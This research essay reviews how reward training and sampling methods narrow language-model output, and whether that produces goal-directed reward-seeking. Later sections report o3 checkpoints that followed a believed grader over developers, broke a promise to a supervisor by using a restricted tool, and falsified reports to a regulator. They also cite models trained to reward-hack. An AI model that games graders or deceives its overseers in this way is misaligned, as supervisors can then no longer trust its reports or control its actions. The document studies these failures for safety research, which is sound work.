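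Hanna and Ameisen propose a stricter test. An internal representation of a later word must cause the model both to write that word and to prepare the text before it. For example, a model that is about to call someone "an accountant" has to choose "an" before the noun. Of five Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, only the largest did this reliably. Suppressing its representation of the coming noun made "an" less likely. In rhyming couplets, the larger models settled on a rhyme in advance, but the researchers found little sign that these models shaped the rest of the line to lead up to it.

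These models had all gone through later training, so their narrowness had not given them much ability to plan ahead. Hanna and Ameisen, however, suggest why reinforcement learning might help. In pretraining, a model that wrongly predicts "a" is still given the correct "an" before it predicts the noun. In reinforcement learning, it has to continue from its own mistake, which puts more pressure on it to plan.

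Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, used a similar test to compare the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B on short programming problems. Among problems the tuned model could solve, they found that it planned ahead on 13 and improvised on 11. The base model solved all 11 of the improvised problems but only 7 of the other 13. Some gap between the two models was likely in any case, because the problems were chosen from those the tuned model solved.

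The base model also planned, but sometimes toward a wrong answer. When it had to write a formula for the tetrahedral numbers (1, 4, 10, 20 and so on), its internal state represented both a symbol from the correct formula and one from an incorrect formula, and it wrote the incorrect formula. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the wrong symbol, the model wrote the correct formula. The tuned model represented only the correct plan. In this case, later training seems to have helped the model choose between plans it could already form.

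## Separating concentration from reward training

Most of the tuned models in these comparisons had gone through reward training and also produced narrower output, so it is hard to tell which change made them better at acting. The two changes can be separated, because software can concentrate a base model's output without further training, and developers can alter reward training to preserve more variety. If concentration makes a model an agent, a base model should begin to pursue goals once its output is narrow enough, and a reward-trained model whose output stays varied should not.

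### Sharpening a base model

The simplest way to concentrate a model's output is to lower the temperature. A temperature of 0.25 raises every next-token probability to the fourth power and then rescales. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, apply the power to the probability of the whole text instead:

p_α(x) = p₀(x)^α / Z

They call this the power distribution. An α of 1 gives the base model, and they mostly used an α of 4.

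The two methods can favor different outputs. Suppose one opening has a probability of 0.4 and always leads to the same answer, while another has a probability of 0.6 and leads to either of two answers, each with a total probability of 0.3. Sampling at a temperature of 0.25 produces the second opening 84% of the time, because the temperature is applied to the probabilities of the openings alone. The power distribution gives the first opening a probability of 61%, because it leads to the most probable complete answer. Power sampling therefore takes later steps into account, which Karan and Du compare to planning.

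Adding up the probabilities of all possible texts is infeasible, so the program approximates the distribution by repeated rewriting. It generates a block of 192 tokens, picks a random position in the text, and has the model rewrite everything from there to the end of the block. It then keeps either the old or the new version, strongly favoring the more probable one. After ten rewrites, it moves on to the next block. On math problems, this method generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

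The table shows the share of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved in one attempt. The GRPO version had reward training on math problems only.

| | Competition math (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

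On the math problems, a low temperature alone produced two thirds of the gain from reward training, and power sampling produced 87% of it. With many attempts per problem, power sampling solved as many math problems as the base model, while GRPO solved fewer. *Scalable Power Sampling*, a later paper with a faster method, argues that such results strongly support the view that the reasoning abilities credited to reinforcement learning are mostly already present in the base model.

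Power sampling removes any outside information about which answers are right, but the experiment still contains something that resembles a reward. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) shows that the power distribution is the tilted distribution for a model whose reward is the log-probability of its own text. Raters who prefer familiar text would produce a distribution of the same form.

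Without that information, sharpening helps only if right answers are more probable than wrong ones. In the earlier example with a common and a rare correct method, the effect of setting α to 4 depends on whether the wrong answers are all alike.

| | Wrong | Common method | Rare method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before sharpening | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| After, with one wrong answer | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
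| After, with six equally likely wrong answers | 0.07 | 0.92 | 0.01 |

Sharpening works well on math problems if mistakes are scattered and correct solutions agree. But it makes a popular misconception more common in the model's answers, as majority voting did on TruthfulQA.

### Whether the gain comes from concentration

*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) found that practical samplers do not get close to the power distribution. One sampler keeps 64 partial answers and periodically copies the promising ones. By the end, the 64 answers had only six distinct beginnings among them. With Qwen2.5-7B, this sampler solved 70.6% of the MATH500 problems, compared with 63.1% for sampling at a low temperature. A much cruder rule, which generated 16 answers in parallel and replaced them every 64 tokens with copies of the four most probable,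 solved 70.0%.

Talwar and colleagues then trained models to match the power distribution, using reinforcement learning with the model's own log-probability as the reward. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B improved from 73.1% to 78.4% on MATH500, the best result of any method they tried on it. But the base version collapsed into very short answers, because a short text usually has a higher probability than a long one. The cruder samplers had avoided this problem because they did not reach the power distribution.

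The degree of sharpening also mattered. In the instruction-tuned model, an α of 1.5 raised the share of problems solved within many attempts by making useful solutions easier to find, but an α of 4 lowered it by removing some of those solutions.

Models can learn to produce sharpened answers without search. In *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), choosing among sixteen candidates raised an untrained model's score by 12.4 percentage points. After training to imitate the sharpened distribution, the model gained 11.6 of those points with a single answer. The training changed the model itself, but only by making it produce more reliably the answers to which it already assigned high probability.

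A sharpened model doesn't change its behavior when the usual means fail, which is the most important feature of goal pursuit. If most people in the training text give up after a command fails twice, sharpening makes the model give up more often, whereas reward training on completed tasks would tend to make it give up less often. A sharpened model may look persistent on math problems because the most typical text there is a worked solution, but on another prompt the most typical text could be an apology.

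### Picking the best of several outputs

In best-of-n sampling, a program draws n outputs from a model, scores them and returns the best one. Let F(x) be the probability that a single output scores no higher than x, and F⁻(x) the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two outputs have the same score, the program returns x with probability

F(x)ⁿ − F⁻(x)ⁿ

The first term is the probability that none of the n outputs ranks above x, and the second subtracts the cases in which x does not appear.

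Researchers often measure how far this moves the output from the reference model with the formula

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, the formula gives 1.84 nats, or about 2.6 bits. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely outputs and one is better, the true KL never exceeds 0.69 nats, but the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when every output is so improbable that the n samples are almost certain to differ, as with long texts.

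Best-of-n improves scores with little concentration. With n = 16, an output must be among the 16 samples to be chosen, so its probability can increase at most sixteenfold. A model that could write millions of different plans for a weekend in Lisbon can still write a great many of them. Yet the chosen output can beat a single output from the reference model in up to 94% of comparisons, because the limit is n/(n + 1). Beirami and colleagues cite several experiments in which best-of-n achieved a better balance between win rate and KL divergence than reward training with a penalty.

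If the scorer checks correctness perfectly, best-of-n accuracy equals pass@n. The model is unchanged, so best-of-n is selecting among existing behavior.

But the model and the scorer together can pursue a goal. The walker with the memorized list of paths gets past a blocked center cell 49% of the time. If a program tests five of its paths on a map and uses one that works, the walker arrives 96% of the time. If someone blocks a different cell, the program will select different paths. The combined system reaches the same goal by different means, although the walker has no information that anything is blocked.

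The same program cannot help the walker that always replays one zigzag path, because all five candidates would run into the obstacle. Concentration prevents goal pursuit here because selection requires some variety among the candidates. The method also requires a way to test outputs before using them, so it does not help with steps that the system can neither test nor undo.

### Conditioning on a high rating

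Developers can also put ratings into the training text. They collect texts that people have rated, write each rating at the start of its text, and train a model on the result with the ordinary likelihood loss. A user then starts the prompt with a high rating, and the model continues with the kind of text that usually follows one. By Bayes' rule, the distribution is

p(x | high rating) ∝ p₀(x) × P(high rating | x)

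The model's outputs are as varied as the highly rated texts in the data. If half of those texts pursue aim A and half pursue aim B, half of the outputs will pursue each aim.

Decision transformers apply this method to games and robot control, with results somewhat competitive with conventional reinforcement learning. This training is harder, however, because the model must learn what texts with every rating look like, not just how to write a good one. The model also learns nothing about what its own actions will lead to, which is the weakness Douglas and colleagues described in models asked for winning play.

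Conditioning is attractive mainly because it lets a user request a good result without requesting the highest possible one. Suppose a tenth of all answers earn 9 points, and one in a million is a trick that earns 10 by fooling the raters. If the user requests at least 9 points, only about one output in 100,000 is a trick. Under reward training with a reverse-KL penalty and a beta of 0.05, the optimal policy would produce a trick more than 99.9% of the time. The advantage of conditioning shrinks as the requested rating rises, and a request for exactly 10 points produces only tricks.

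Conditioning selects among the kinds of behavior in the data, including that of people pursuing goals. The model may imitate someone who finds a way around an obstacle, but only as well as it has learned to predict such people.

### Giving every good answer the same probability

Turning to reward training that keeps variety, GX-Chen and colleagues change the rewards so that the optimum is equally likely to produce any good output. They call the method mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). For each batch of outputs, the training program does the following:

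1. It sets a threshold for a good score, such as 1 for a correct answer.
2. Among the good outputs, it finds the one with the highest probability under the reference model. This output, z, is the anchor.
3. It replaces the reward of each good output y with R(z) + β[log p₀(z) − log p₀(y)].
4. It leaves all other rewards alone and updates the model as usual.

In the example with β = 0.5, the common method is the anchor, so its reward stays at 1. The rare method is a third as probable under the reference model, so its reward rises to 1 + 0.5 ln 3, or about 1.55. This bonus exactly offsets the difference in reference probability, so at the optimum each method has a probability of 0.44 and the wrong answer has 0.12. Without MARA, the common method has 0.62, the rare method 0.21 and the wrong answer 0.17, so the optimum with MARA is both more varied and more often correct.

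For long texts, a perfect solution to this objective might be undesirable. There are vastly more long, rambling correct answers than short ones, so a model that gave every correct answer the same probability would nearly always ramble. Sharpening the base model had the opposite effect and made it too brief. Ordinary training starts from a sensible model and stops long before it reaches the perfect solution.

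GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on creative requests with Qwen3-1.7B, using one reward model for training and another for evaluation. On the evaluation model, MARA scored 1.45 with a reverse-KL penalty and 1.60 with a forward-KL penalty, compared with 1.32 for GRPO. It produced an average of 4.1 distinct kinds of answer with the reverse-KL penalty and 4.6 with the forward-KL penalty, compared with 4.0 for both GRPO and the base model. But on a measure of variety in meaning, MARA scored no higher than GRPO and lower than the base model.

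MARA was also used with a model that designs drug molecules. In one task, the model found an average of 6,834 different high-scoring molecules within a fixed budget using MARA, compared with 6,569 using the standard method. The molecules were not more varied in overall structure. MARA improved results in both experiments, but its effect on variety depended on the measure.

### Matching the distribution of rewards

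Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, set out to replace reward maximization with matching a distribution. A small extra network estimates log Z for each prompt, where Z is the number that makes the target probabilities add up to one. Training then reduces the squared error

[log Z + log q(x) − R(x)/β − log p₀(x)]²

The error is zero for every text when the model q equals the tilted distribution, so the target is the same as in RLHF. Zhu and colleagues say they minimize reverse KL to this target because they can sample only from the model.

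If FlowRL produces more variety, the reason must be how it trains. Basic policy-gradient training favors correct answers that are already common. FlowRL's squared error raises an answer's probability only until it reaches the target, and lowers it if it is above the target. This should counteract the tendency to favor the more common of equally good answers.

One practical change alters the target, however. To keep training stable on long texts, Zhu and colleagues divide both log-probabilities by the length of the text. The error is then zero when

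log [q(x)/p₀(x)] = length × [R(x)/β − log Z]

For a text of 1,000 tokens, this has the same effect as making beta a thousand times smaller. Texts with equal lengths and rewards keep their old proportions, but any difference in reward becomes decisive. FlowRL is therefore closer to reward maximization than its description suggests.

The table gives average accuracy over six sets of math problems and, for a separate 7-billion-parameter model, results on the programming problems in LiveCodeBench.

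| | Math, 7B model | Math, 32B model | Programming, one attempt | Programming, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.0% | 22.7% | 30.7% | 49.5% |
| GRPO | 32.5% | 38.3% | 32.8% | 52.3% |
| PPO | 32.0% | 43.3% | 35.1% | 54.5% |
| FlowRL | 35.6% | 48.4% | 37.4% | 56.3% |

FlowRL's solutions to competition problems scored almost twice as high for diversity as PPO's, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In one example about rectangular boxes, the GRPO model applied the same inequality three times without making progress and failed. The FlowRL model assumed that two sides were equal, derived a cubic equation and solved it. The gains also depend on a correction for training on samples from a slightly older copy of the model. Without it, the 7B model's average fell to 26.7%, below GRPO's.

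In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) object that FlowRL still uses the mode-seeking direction of KL. Their alternative compares the sampled answers to each prompt and trains the model to spread its probability over them according to their rewards. On hard optimization problems such as route planning, it scored 43.9% on a measure of solution quality, compared with 40.1% for GRPO. The method can preserve only solutions that appear among the samples, so it is at best a local version of forward KL.

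### Rehearsing old solutions

*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduces DPH-RL, a method that combines reward training with a form of likelihood training. Before training, the model attempts each problem eight times. The problems it nearly always solves are classed as easier, and the rest as harder. On the harder problems, the model gets ordinary reward training without a KL penalty. On the easier ones, it gets no reward, and DPH-RL instead penalizes it for making its own earlier correct solutions less probable.

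With forward KL, this penalty is the ordinary likelihood loss on the stored solutions. Those solutions stay in the data, so rehearsal breaks the loop that normally eliminates rare methods. Another version uses Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric compromise between the two directions of KL.

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B after training to write database queries. Bird is the collection it trained for, and Spider is another of the same kind. The single-attempt figures come from always taking the most probable token. The last column is an average over six sets of math problems, with 8 to 64 attempts each.

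| | Bird, one attempt | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, one attempt | Spider, pass@16 | Math, many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4% | 75.0% | 71.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
| GRPO | 58.5% | 67.7% | 73.0% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| Reverse-KL penalty | 60.0% | 71.8% | 71.0% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 77.4% | 85.7% | 61.0% |

DPH-RL did not prevent narrowing in this model, since pass@16 fell on both query collections. On Bird, it did no better than the reverse-KL penalty. Its advantage was larger on tasks outside the training set, and it fully preserved the model's math ability. In a 32-billion-parameter model, the Jensen–Shannon version raised pass@1 on Bird from 65.0% to 70.5% and pass@16 from 79.8% to 81.9%. GRPO raised pass@1 to 69.4% but lowered pass@16 to 78.8%.

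Li, Hao and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to reverse KL, but their comparison changes more than the direction of the divergence. The forward-KL version also trains on stored solutions from the original model, while a reverse-KL penalty uses the current model's outputs. Rehearsing those stored solutions may account for much of the forward-KL version's benefit.

### The target or the divergence?

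In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) kept the target fixed and varied the divergence. Their target is the base model's distribution with wrong answers removed and the proportions of the correct ones unchanged. A single setting moves the training objective gradually from forward KL at 0 to reverse KL at 1. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters to write proofs in Lean, a formal language in which software can check every step, and tested it on 200 new problems.

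With a setting close to reverse KL, the model did about as well on one attempt as the GRPO model. With a setting of 0.25, it had the highest pass@256 of all the methods compared and still beat the base model on one attempt. No setting was best on both one attempt and pass@256. On one problem examined closely, the GRPO model wrote the same proof 16 times.

Kruszewski and colleagues conclude that variety disappears because of the divergence, not the target, whereas GX-Chen and colleagues blame the target. Part of their disagreement is about what counts as variety. A filtered copy of the base model is varied enough for Kruszewski and colleagues, but GX-Chen and colleagues want every good answer to be probable, including those the base model rarely gives. If variety is measured against the base model, the Lean results support Kruszewski and colleagues, because coverage changed while the target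 stayed the same. Those results do not show whether the limited network has a different optimum for each divergence or whether training takes a different path.

### Varied means and a fixed end

A model can vary its means without changing its end, as Lean proofs illustrate. Every rewarded proof establishes the theorem in the prompt, whichever earlier results it relies on, so a model that can produce ten proofs is no less directed at the theorem than a model that can produce one. FlowRL and DPH-RL often beat GRPO with a single attempt, and they also did better with many. These experiments are therefore evidence against the idea that a model must lose most of its variety to become good at reaching an end.

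But a model can solve more problems without pursuing a goal. Researchers could test for goal pursuit by removing from Lean's library a result that the model's usual proof depends on. The model that wrote the same proof 16 times would fail every time if it kept repeating it. A varied model might sometimes succeed merely because some of its proofs never used the missing result. Better evidence of goal pursuit would be a model switching to proofs that don't need the result after Lean reports that it is missing, as a model that is trying to prove the theorem should.

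If narrow and varied reward-trained models passed this test equally often, concentration would not be the cause. If sharpened base models passed it as often as reward-trained ones, reward training would not be necessary.

### Coverage as a safety measure

Some researchers want to use coverage to keep AI systems from acquiring goals. One design follows from Evan Hubinger's wish for a trained model to remain a conditional of the original model. Developers would train a pure text predictor and steer it only through the prompt, for example by asking it to continue a careful researcher's paper. Coverage ensures that the model can still represent that researcher and many other kinds of writer, and that no single writer's aims dominate on every prompt.

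Conditioning a predictor on top ratings does not ensure that the writer it imitates is harmless. Suppose one writer in a thousand is a manipulator, whose texts get the top rating half the time, while honest writers' texts get it 1% of the time. About 5% of top-rated texts then come from manipulators. If a stricter standard cuts the honest writers' rate to one in 10,000 and leaves the manipulators' rate unchanged, the share rises to 83%. The predictor has no aim of its own and makes no mistake, but under the stricter standard its output is usually what a manipulator would write. If that output can send messages or run programs, it can do what a manipulative agent would do.

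In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose a different design, which they call "Scientist AI". It would have general intelligence but lack goals and the means to act on the world, the two other things they consider necessary for agency. One part of the system would generate causal theories to explain what it has observed, and another would use those theories to answer questions.

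Mode-covering behavior can matter for safety because it keeps less probable theories, and one of those may predict a danger. Suppose the evidence gives a 95% probability to a theory on which a new chemical process is safe, and 5% to one on which it causes an explosion. A system that commits to the most probable theory answers that the process is safe. A system that averages over both reports a 5% risk of an explosion, which is enough to stop most people from trying it.

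Averaging helps only if the system includes the dangerous theory in the average and gives it a reasonable probability. It also does not control how people use the answers. Someone could write a program that asks the Scientist AI what each of a thousand possible actions would lead to, carries out the one most likely to achieve a certain result, and then repeats the process from the new situation. Together, the program and the predictor would pursue that result and change course when something got in the way, much like the walker with a program to test its paths. More accurate predictions would make the combined system more capable. Bengio and colleagues also include safeguards in case agency emerges unexpectedly.

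## Whether narrowing on each prompt adds up to one goal

A model may always write the same proof of one theorem and always suggest the same hotel in Lisbon, but this doesn't show that the two habits are connected. Nearly all the evidence on narrowing compares outputs for a single prompt or a single kind of task. A goal of the model's own would have to guide it across many prompts, including some unlike any in its training. Reward training might narrow a model on every prompt without giving it such a goal.

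### A separate optimum for every prompt

The training objective is an average over prompts. If c is a prompt and P(c) is how often it comes up in training, the objective with a reverse-KL penalty is

J(q) = Σ_c P(c) × [ Σ_x q(x | c) R(c, x) − β KL(q(· | c) ‖ p₀(· | c)) ]

Each bracket depends only on what the model does on one prompt, so maximizing every bracket separately maximizes the whole sum. The optimum is a separate tilted distribution for each prompt. If developers reversed the reward on one prompt, the optimal behavior on all the others would stay the same.

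A lookup table that stores a top-scoring response for every training prompt could therefore earn the maximum reward without a common goal, or even any representation of reward. Suppose there are ten prompts, and on each of them a text directed at aim A and a text directed at aim B both earn full marks. A table that stores one text per prompt can reach the maximum in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. Only two of these serve the same aim on all ten prompts, and the reward does not favor them over the others.

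If A-texts scored slightly higher on every prompt, the best table would contain ten A-texts. They would still be ten separate entries that happen to be the same type, and the table would have no entry for an eleventh prompt.

Language models respond sensibly to prompts they never saw in training, so they are not lookup tables. The objection shows that the training objective does not require a common goal, but it cannot show which of the many models that score equally well on the training prompts a real training run will produce.

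### One network for all prompts

A language model uses the same weights on every prompt, so an update that makes a line of reasoning more likely on one prompt tends to make it more likely on similar ones. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) argues that researchers should describe models in terms of such reusable pieces. Betley uses an earlier definition of a cognitive pattern, which is a computation inside an AI system that influences its actions and can be activated by particular contexts. A narrow pattern might make a robot grab whatever its camera classifies as trash. A broad pattern might make a model first work out how the task will be scored, which could help in almost any training environment.

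The reply to the objection is that training reinforces a broad pattern wherever it earns reward, and each of these updates also strengthens the pattern elsewhere. Training reinforces a narrow pattern only on the few prompts where it is useful. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* applies a similar idea to motivations. The paper uses this term for high-level features between a model's input and its choice of tokens, without implying that the model feels anything. On this view, training reinforces these features along with the outputs they helped produce.

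Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give an exact formula for how common a trait becomes. Let s be a score for how strongly an output shows the trait, and let ω be the output's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. If the scores themselves stay fixed, the average level of the trait changes by

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

where Cov is the covariance over the model's outputs before the step. This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait in a population. Suppose 10% of a model's outputs mention the grader, and a training step makes those outputs 1.5 times as probable on average. The covariance is 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05, so the share rises to 15%. The reward need not depend on the trait at all, as long as the trait tends to occur in outputs that score well for other reasons.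 Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking.

The first test of the formula used a policy small enough to calculate exactly, with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. The reward depended only on an action's hidden quality, not on a trait that some actions had and others lacked. Training made the trait more common if it was found more often among good actions, and rarer if it was found more often among bad ones.

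That experiment also supports the objection. Its policy was a table, so the entry for one prompt had no influence on the entry for another, yet the trait spread over hundreds of prompts. A trait that becomes more common throughout training may therefore have a separate cause on each prompt. Evidence for a shared cause has to come from prompts or beliefs that training did not cover.

Soubki and colleagues also trained a language model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, which was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The researchers measured how much a wrong suggestion swayed the model on a fixed set of 512 other questions, and the formula closely tracked the change. This confirms that they could estimate the covariance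 well from samples. It does not explain why the covariance has that value, since the Price equation holds for any change in a distribution.

A more predictive formula has to include how fast training reinforces a behavior. Policy-gradient training strengthens common outputs faster than equally good rare ones, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies the same rule to whole behaviors. Under GRPO, a behavior that occurs in a fraction π of a model's attempts, with rewards g standard deviations above those of the alternatives, gains weight in proportion to gπ(1 − π). With the same advantage, a behavior that occurs in half of all attempts therefore gains weight about 25 times as fast as one that occurs in 1% of them. In the report's 318 training runs, a behavior's frequency after supervised fine-tuning and its advantage under the reward together predicted its later course better than the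 frequency alone.

### When a shared pattern beats local skills

*Physics of RL*, a post from Apollo Research, a group that studies deception in AI models, uses a toy model to study when training would favor reward-seeking. It loosely defines a reward-seeker as a model that, across a set of environments, habitually reasons about wanting reward and acts accordingly. A habit such as thrift would help in environments that reward saving money but hurt in those that reward luxury. Reward-seeking helps wherever a sufficiently capable model can work out what is rewarded, so it is a natural candidate for a goal that many environments would reinforce.

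In each environment, the model's expected reward is

z × S + (1 − z) × L

Here z is the probability that an attempt involves reward-seeking reasoning. S, which the post calls the reward-seeking skill, is the average reward of attempts that involve such reasoning, and L, the local skill, is the average reward of attempts that do not. Training raises z as long as S is larger than L, but both skills also improve with practice. If L catches up before z has risen much, the model ends up scoring well without thinking about reward.

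The toy model makes several simplifying assumptions:

- Every attempt is either reward-seeking or not, with nothing in between.
- Reward-seeking is very rare at the start.
- Either kind of attempt can eventually earn the full reward.
- Each skill improves faster the more often the model uses it.
- Getting better at one skill does not improve the other.
- Practice in one environment can carry over to others, and the effects from different environments add up.
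- The model trains on all environments at once.

In a single environment, reward-seeking can outcompete the local skill in two ways. It may start with higher rewards and spread before the local skill catches up, or it may start without an advantage but soon gain one by improving faster.

With many environments, the result depends on what carries over between them. We can see this in a simplified version that holds S constant. Suppose each of N environments passes on a fraction τ of its push toward reward-seeking to every other environment, while local skills do not carry over at all. The push in each environment is then stronger by a factor of

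K = 1 + τ(N − 1)

While z is small, 1/z falls at a rate of about K(S − L). Suppose the advantage S − L adds up to 10 by the time the local skill catches up. In a single environment, a z of 1% would only rise to about 1.1%, because 1/z would fall from 100 to about 90. The table shows how many environments it takes for reward-seeking to reach 50% in the same time if τ is 0.1.

| Reward-seeking at the start | Environments needed |
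|---|---|
| 1% | about 100 |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| 0.01% | about 10,000 |

*Physics of RL* calls this number the critical diversity. In its simulations, as in the table, the critical diversity rises as the starting probability falls, following a roughly straight line on a log-log plot. A very low starting probability therefore gives no lasting protection, because enough additional environments can always offset it.

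This result depends heavily on local skills not carrying over between environments. If they carried over as well as reward-seeking does, they would improve K times as fast and catch up K times as soon. The stronger push would then last proportionally less time, so adding environments would make no difference.

The post also simulates up to 10,000 environments that differ in how easy they are to learn and how similar they are to one another. More diversity still led to more reward-seeking, assuming that reward-seeking is an advantage on average and that it carries over at least as well as the other skills.

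One commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic also carries over well between tasks and has nothing to do with reward-seeking. This is a serious problem for the inference from varied training to reward-seeking. The toy model counts every method that does not involve thinking about reward as a local skill, including general habits such as checking one's work or rereading the instructions. If such habits carry over as well as thoughts about the grader do, varied training would produce a generally competent model with no common goal.

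The same commenter raised the issue of the extra reasoning that reward-seeking requires. Working out what a grader will reward does not solve an equation, so a reward-seeker still needs most of the skill that would let it succeed without reward-seeking. Training might therefore favor the shorter route that skips the thoughts about reward. But the post notes that this dependence on skill could also help reward-seeking persist. If attempts that involve reward-seeking benefit from every improvement in local skill, it will be harder for attempts that rely on local skill alone to overtake them.

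To settle such questions, the post suggests fine-tuning a model to think about reward more often, then training it on one environment at a time. Researchers could measure whether thoughts about reward carry over to new environments better than other skills do. They could then train on larger sets of environments and see whether reward-seeking becomes dominant even when it starts out less common.

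*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on December 3, 2026, introduces a more general theory called trait selection decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research tested it on several reinforcement-learning pipelines. The framework predicts that more varied training with the same amount of computation favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

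When computation is limited, training on more environments favors strategies that work in all of them. Suppose a developer has enough computation for 10,000 attempts. Spread over ten environments, they give each skill specific to one environment 1,000 attempts of practice. Spread over 1,000 environments, they give each such skill ten. A strategy that is equally useful everywhere gets up to 10,000 in both cases. This applies to any strategy that works across environments, whether or not it involves the grader. Varied training should therefore make a model approach tasks more uniformly, but experiments are needed to find out whether it approaches them with the grader in mind.

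### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

We cannot answer that question by observing good behavior on a wide range of tests, because models with different goals can behave identically in training. In a well-known example, developers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right, which looked the same as seeking the coin until someone moved the coin. A model whose goal is good code and one whose goal is a high score will also write the same code as long as the grader rewards good code.

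*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separates the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. The grader is whatever scores the model's outputs, such as a reward model in training or a program in a test. The paper defines reward-seeking as the extent to which a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

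They fine-tuned the model on synthetic academic papers, news articles and textbook passages written as though a false claim were true. This is ordinary likelihood training on invented text. They could have put a statement about the grader in the prompt instead, but a capable model may treat it as a trick.

A single belief would not be enough. Suppose the documents say that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, and the model starts to use more of them. It may be trying to please the grader, but it may also have inferred that users like comprehensions, or the documents may simply have brought comprehensions to the fore. Højmark and colleagues therefore set the grader against another authority and trained two copies of each model. One copy learned that the grader rewards comprehensions while the developer prefers for-loops, a longer way of doing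 the same thing. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = rate(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − rate(G prefers not-f, D prefers f)

where G is the grader, D is the other authority, and "rate" is how often the outputs have the feature f and not its opposite. The table shows what four imaginary models would score if f is the use of comprehensions.

| Imaginary model | Comprehensions if the grader rewards them | Comprehensions if the grader rewards loops | Grader gap |
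|---|---|---|---|
| Always uses comprehensions | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Usually follows the developer | 10% | 90% | −80 points |
| Usually follows the grader | 90% | 10% | +80 points |

The first model is completely predictable and the second is as random as possible, but both have a gap of zero. The gap can therefore detect an aim that measures of variety would miss. A fixed style cancels out, however narrow it is, so the gap reflects only behavior that changes with the grader's supposed preference. The model has to change its actions when it learns that different ones lead to reward, like the mouse that goes the other way once it has learned that the cheese has moved.

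### What happened over the o3 run

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to several checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. On three matters of coding style, the checkpoints often followed the grader even when users or developers had said they wanted something else, and the gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap stayed small and changed comparatively little. The researchers also used a fictional EU regulation as another control.

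Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) also reports the effect in a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it could not complete the task without that tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards completing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The paper gives the share of runs in which each copy broke its promise.

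| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise less often than the earlier one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so it would have seemed the more honest of the two in a test that happened to reward honesty. It often stated the choice explicitly in its written reasoning. A second test, in which the model faces negative consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator, had a similar result.

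For a given belief about the grader, the late checkpoint's choice was more predictable on average than the earlier checkpoint's, with an entropy of 0.50 bits compared with 0.88. When runs under both beliefs are pooled, the late checkpoint's choice was less predictable. It broke its promise in 48% of runs, which gives an entropy of 0.999 bits, compared with 0.90 for the earlier checkpoint. Knowing the model's belief about the grader therefore removes half a bit of uncertainty about the late checkpoint's choice, but only 0.02 bits about the earlier one's. Training had concentrated the model on opposite actions under opposite beliefs, as one would expect if both actions served the same end.

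In another case, a user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. A tuned model that nearly always picks 17 would have passed this test because the grader's description would not have changed its answer.

### Checking the measure

Højmark and colleagues checked whether the gap measures what it should by testing it on models whose dispositions they knew. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained two open models to reward-hack, that is, to exploit flaws in how a task is scored. The one based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had an average grader gap for comprehensions of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less in the one based on Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood's impression that this model had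 internalized hacking less strongly.

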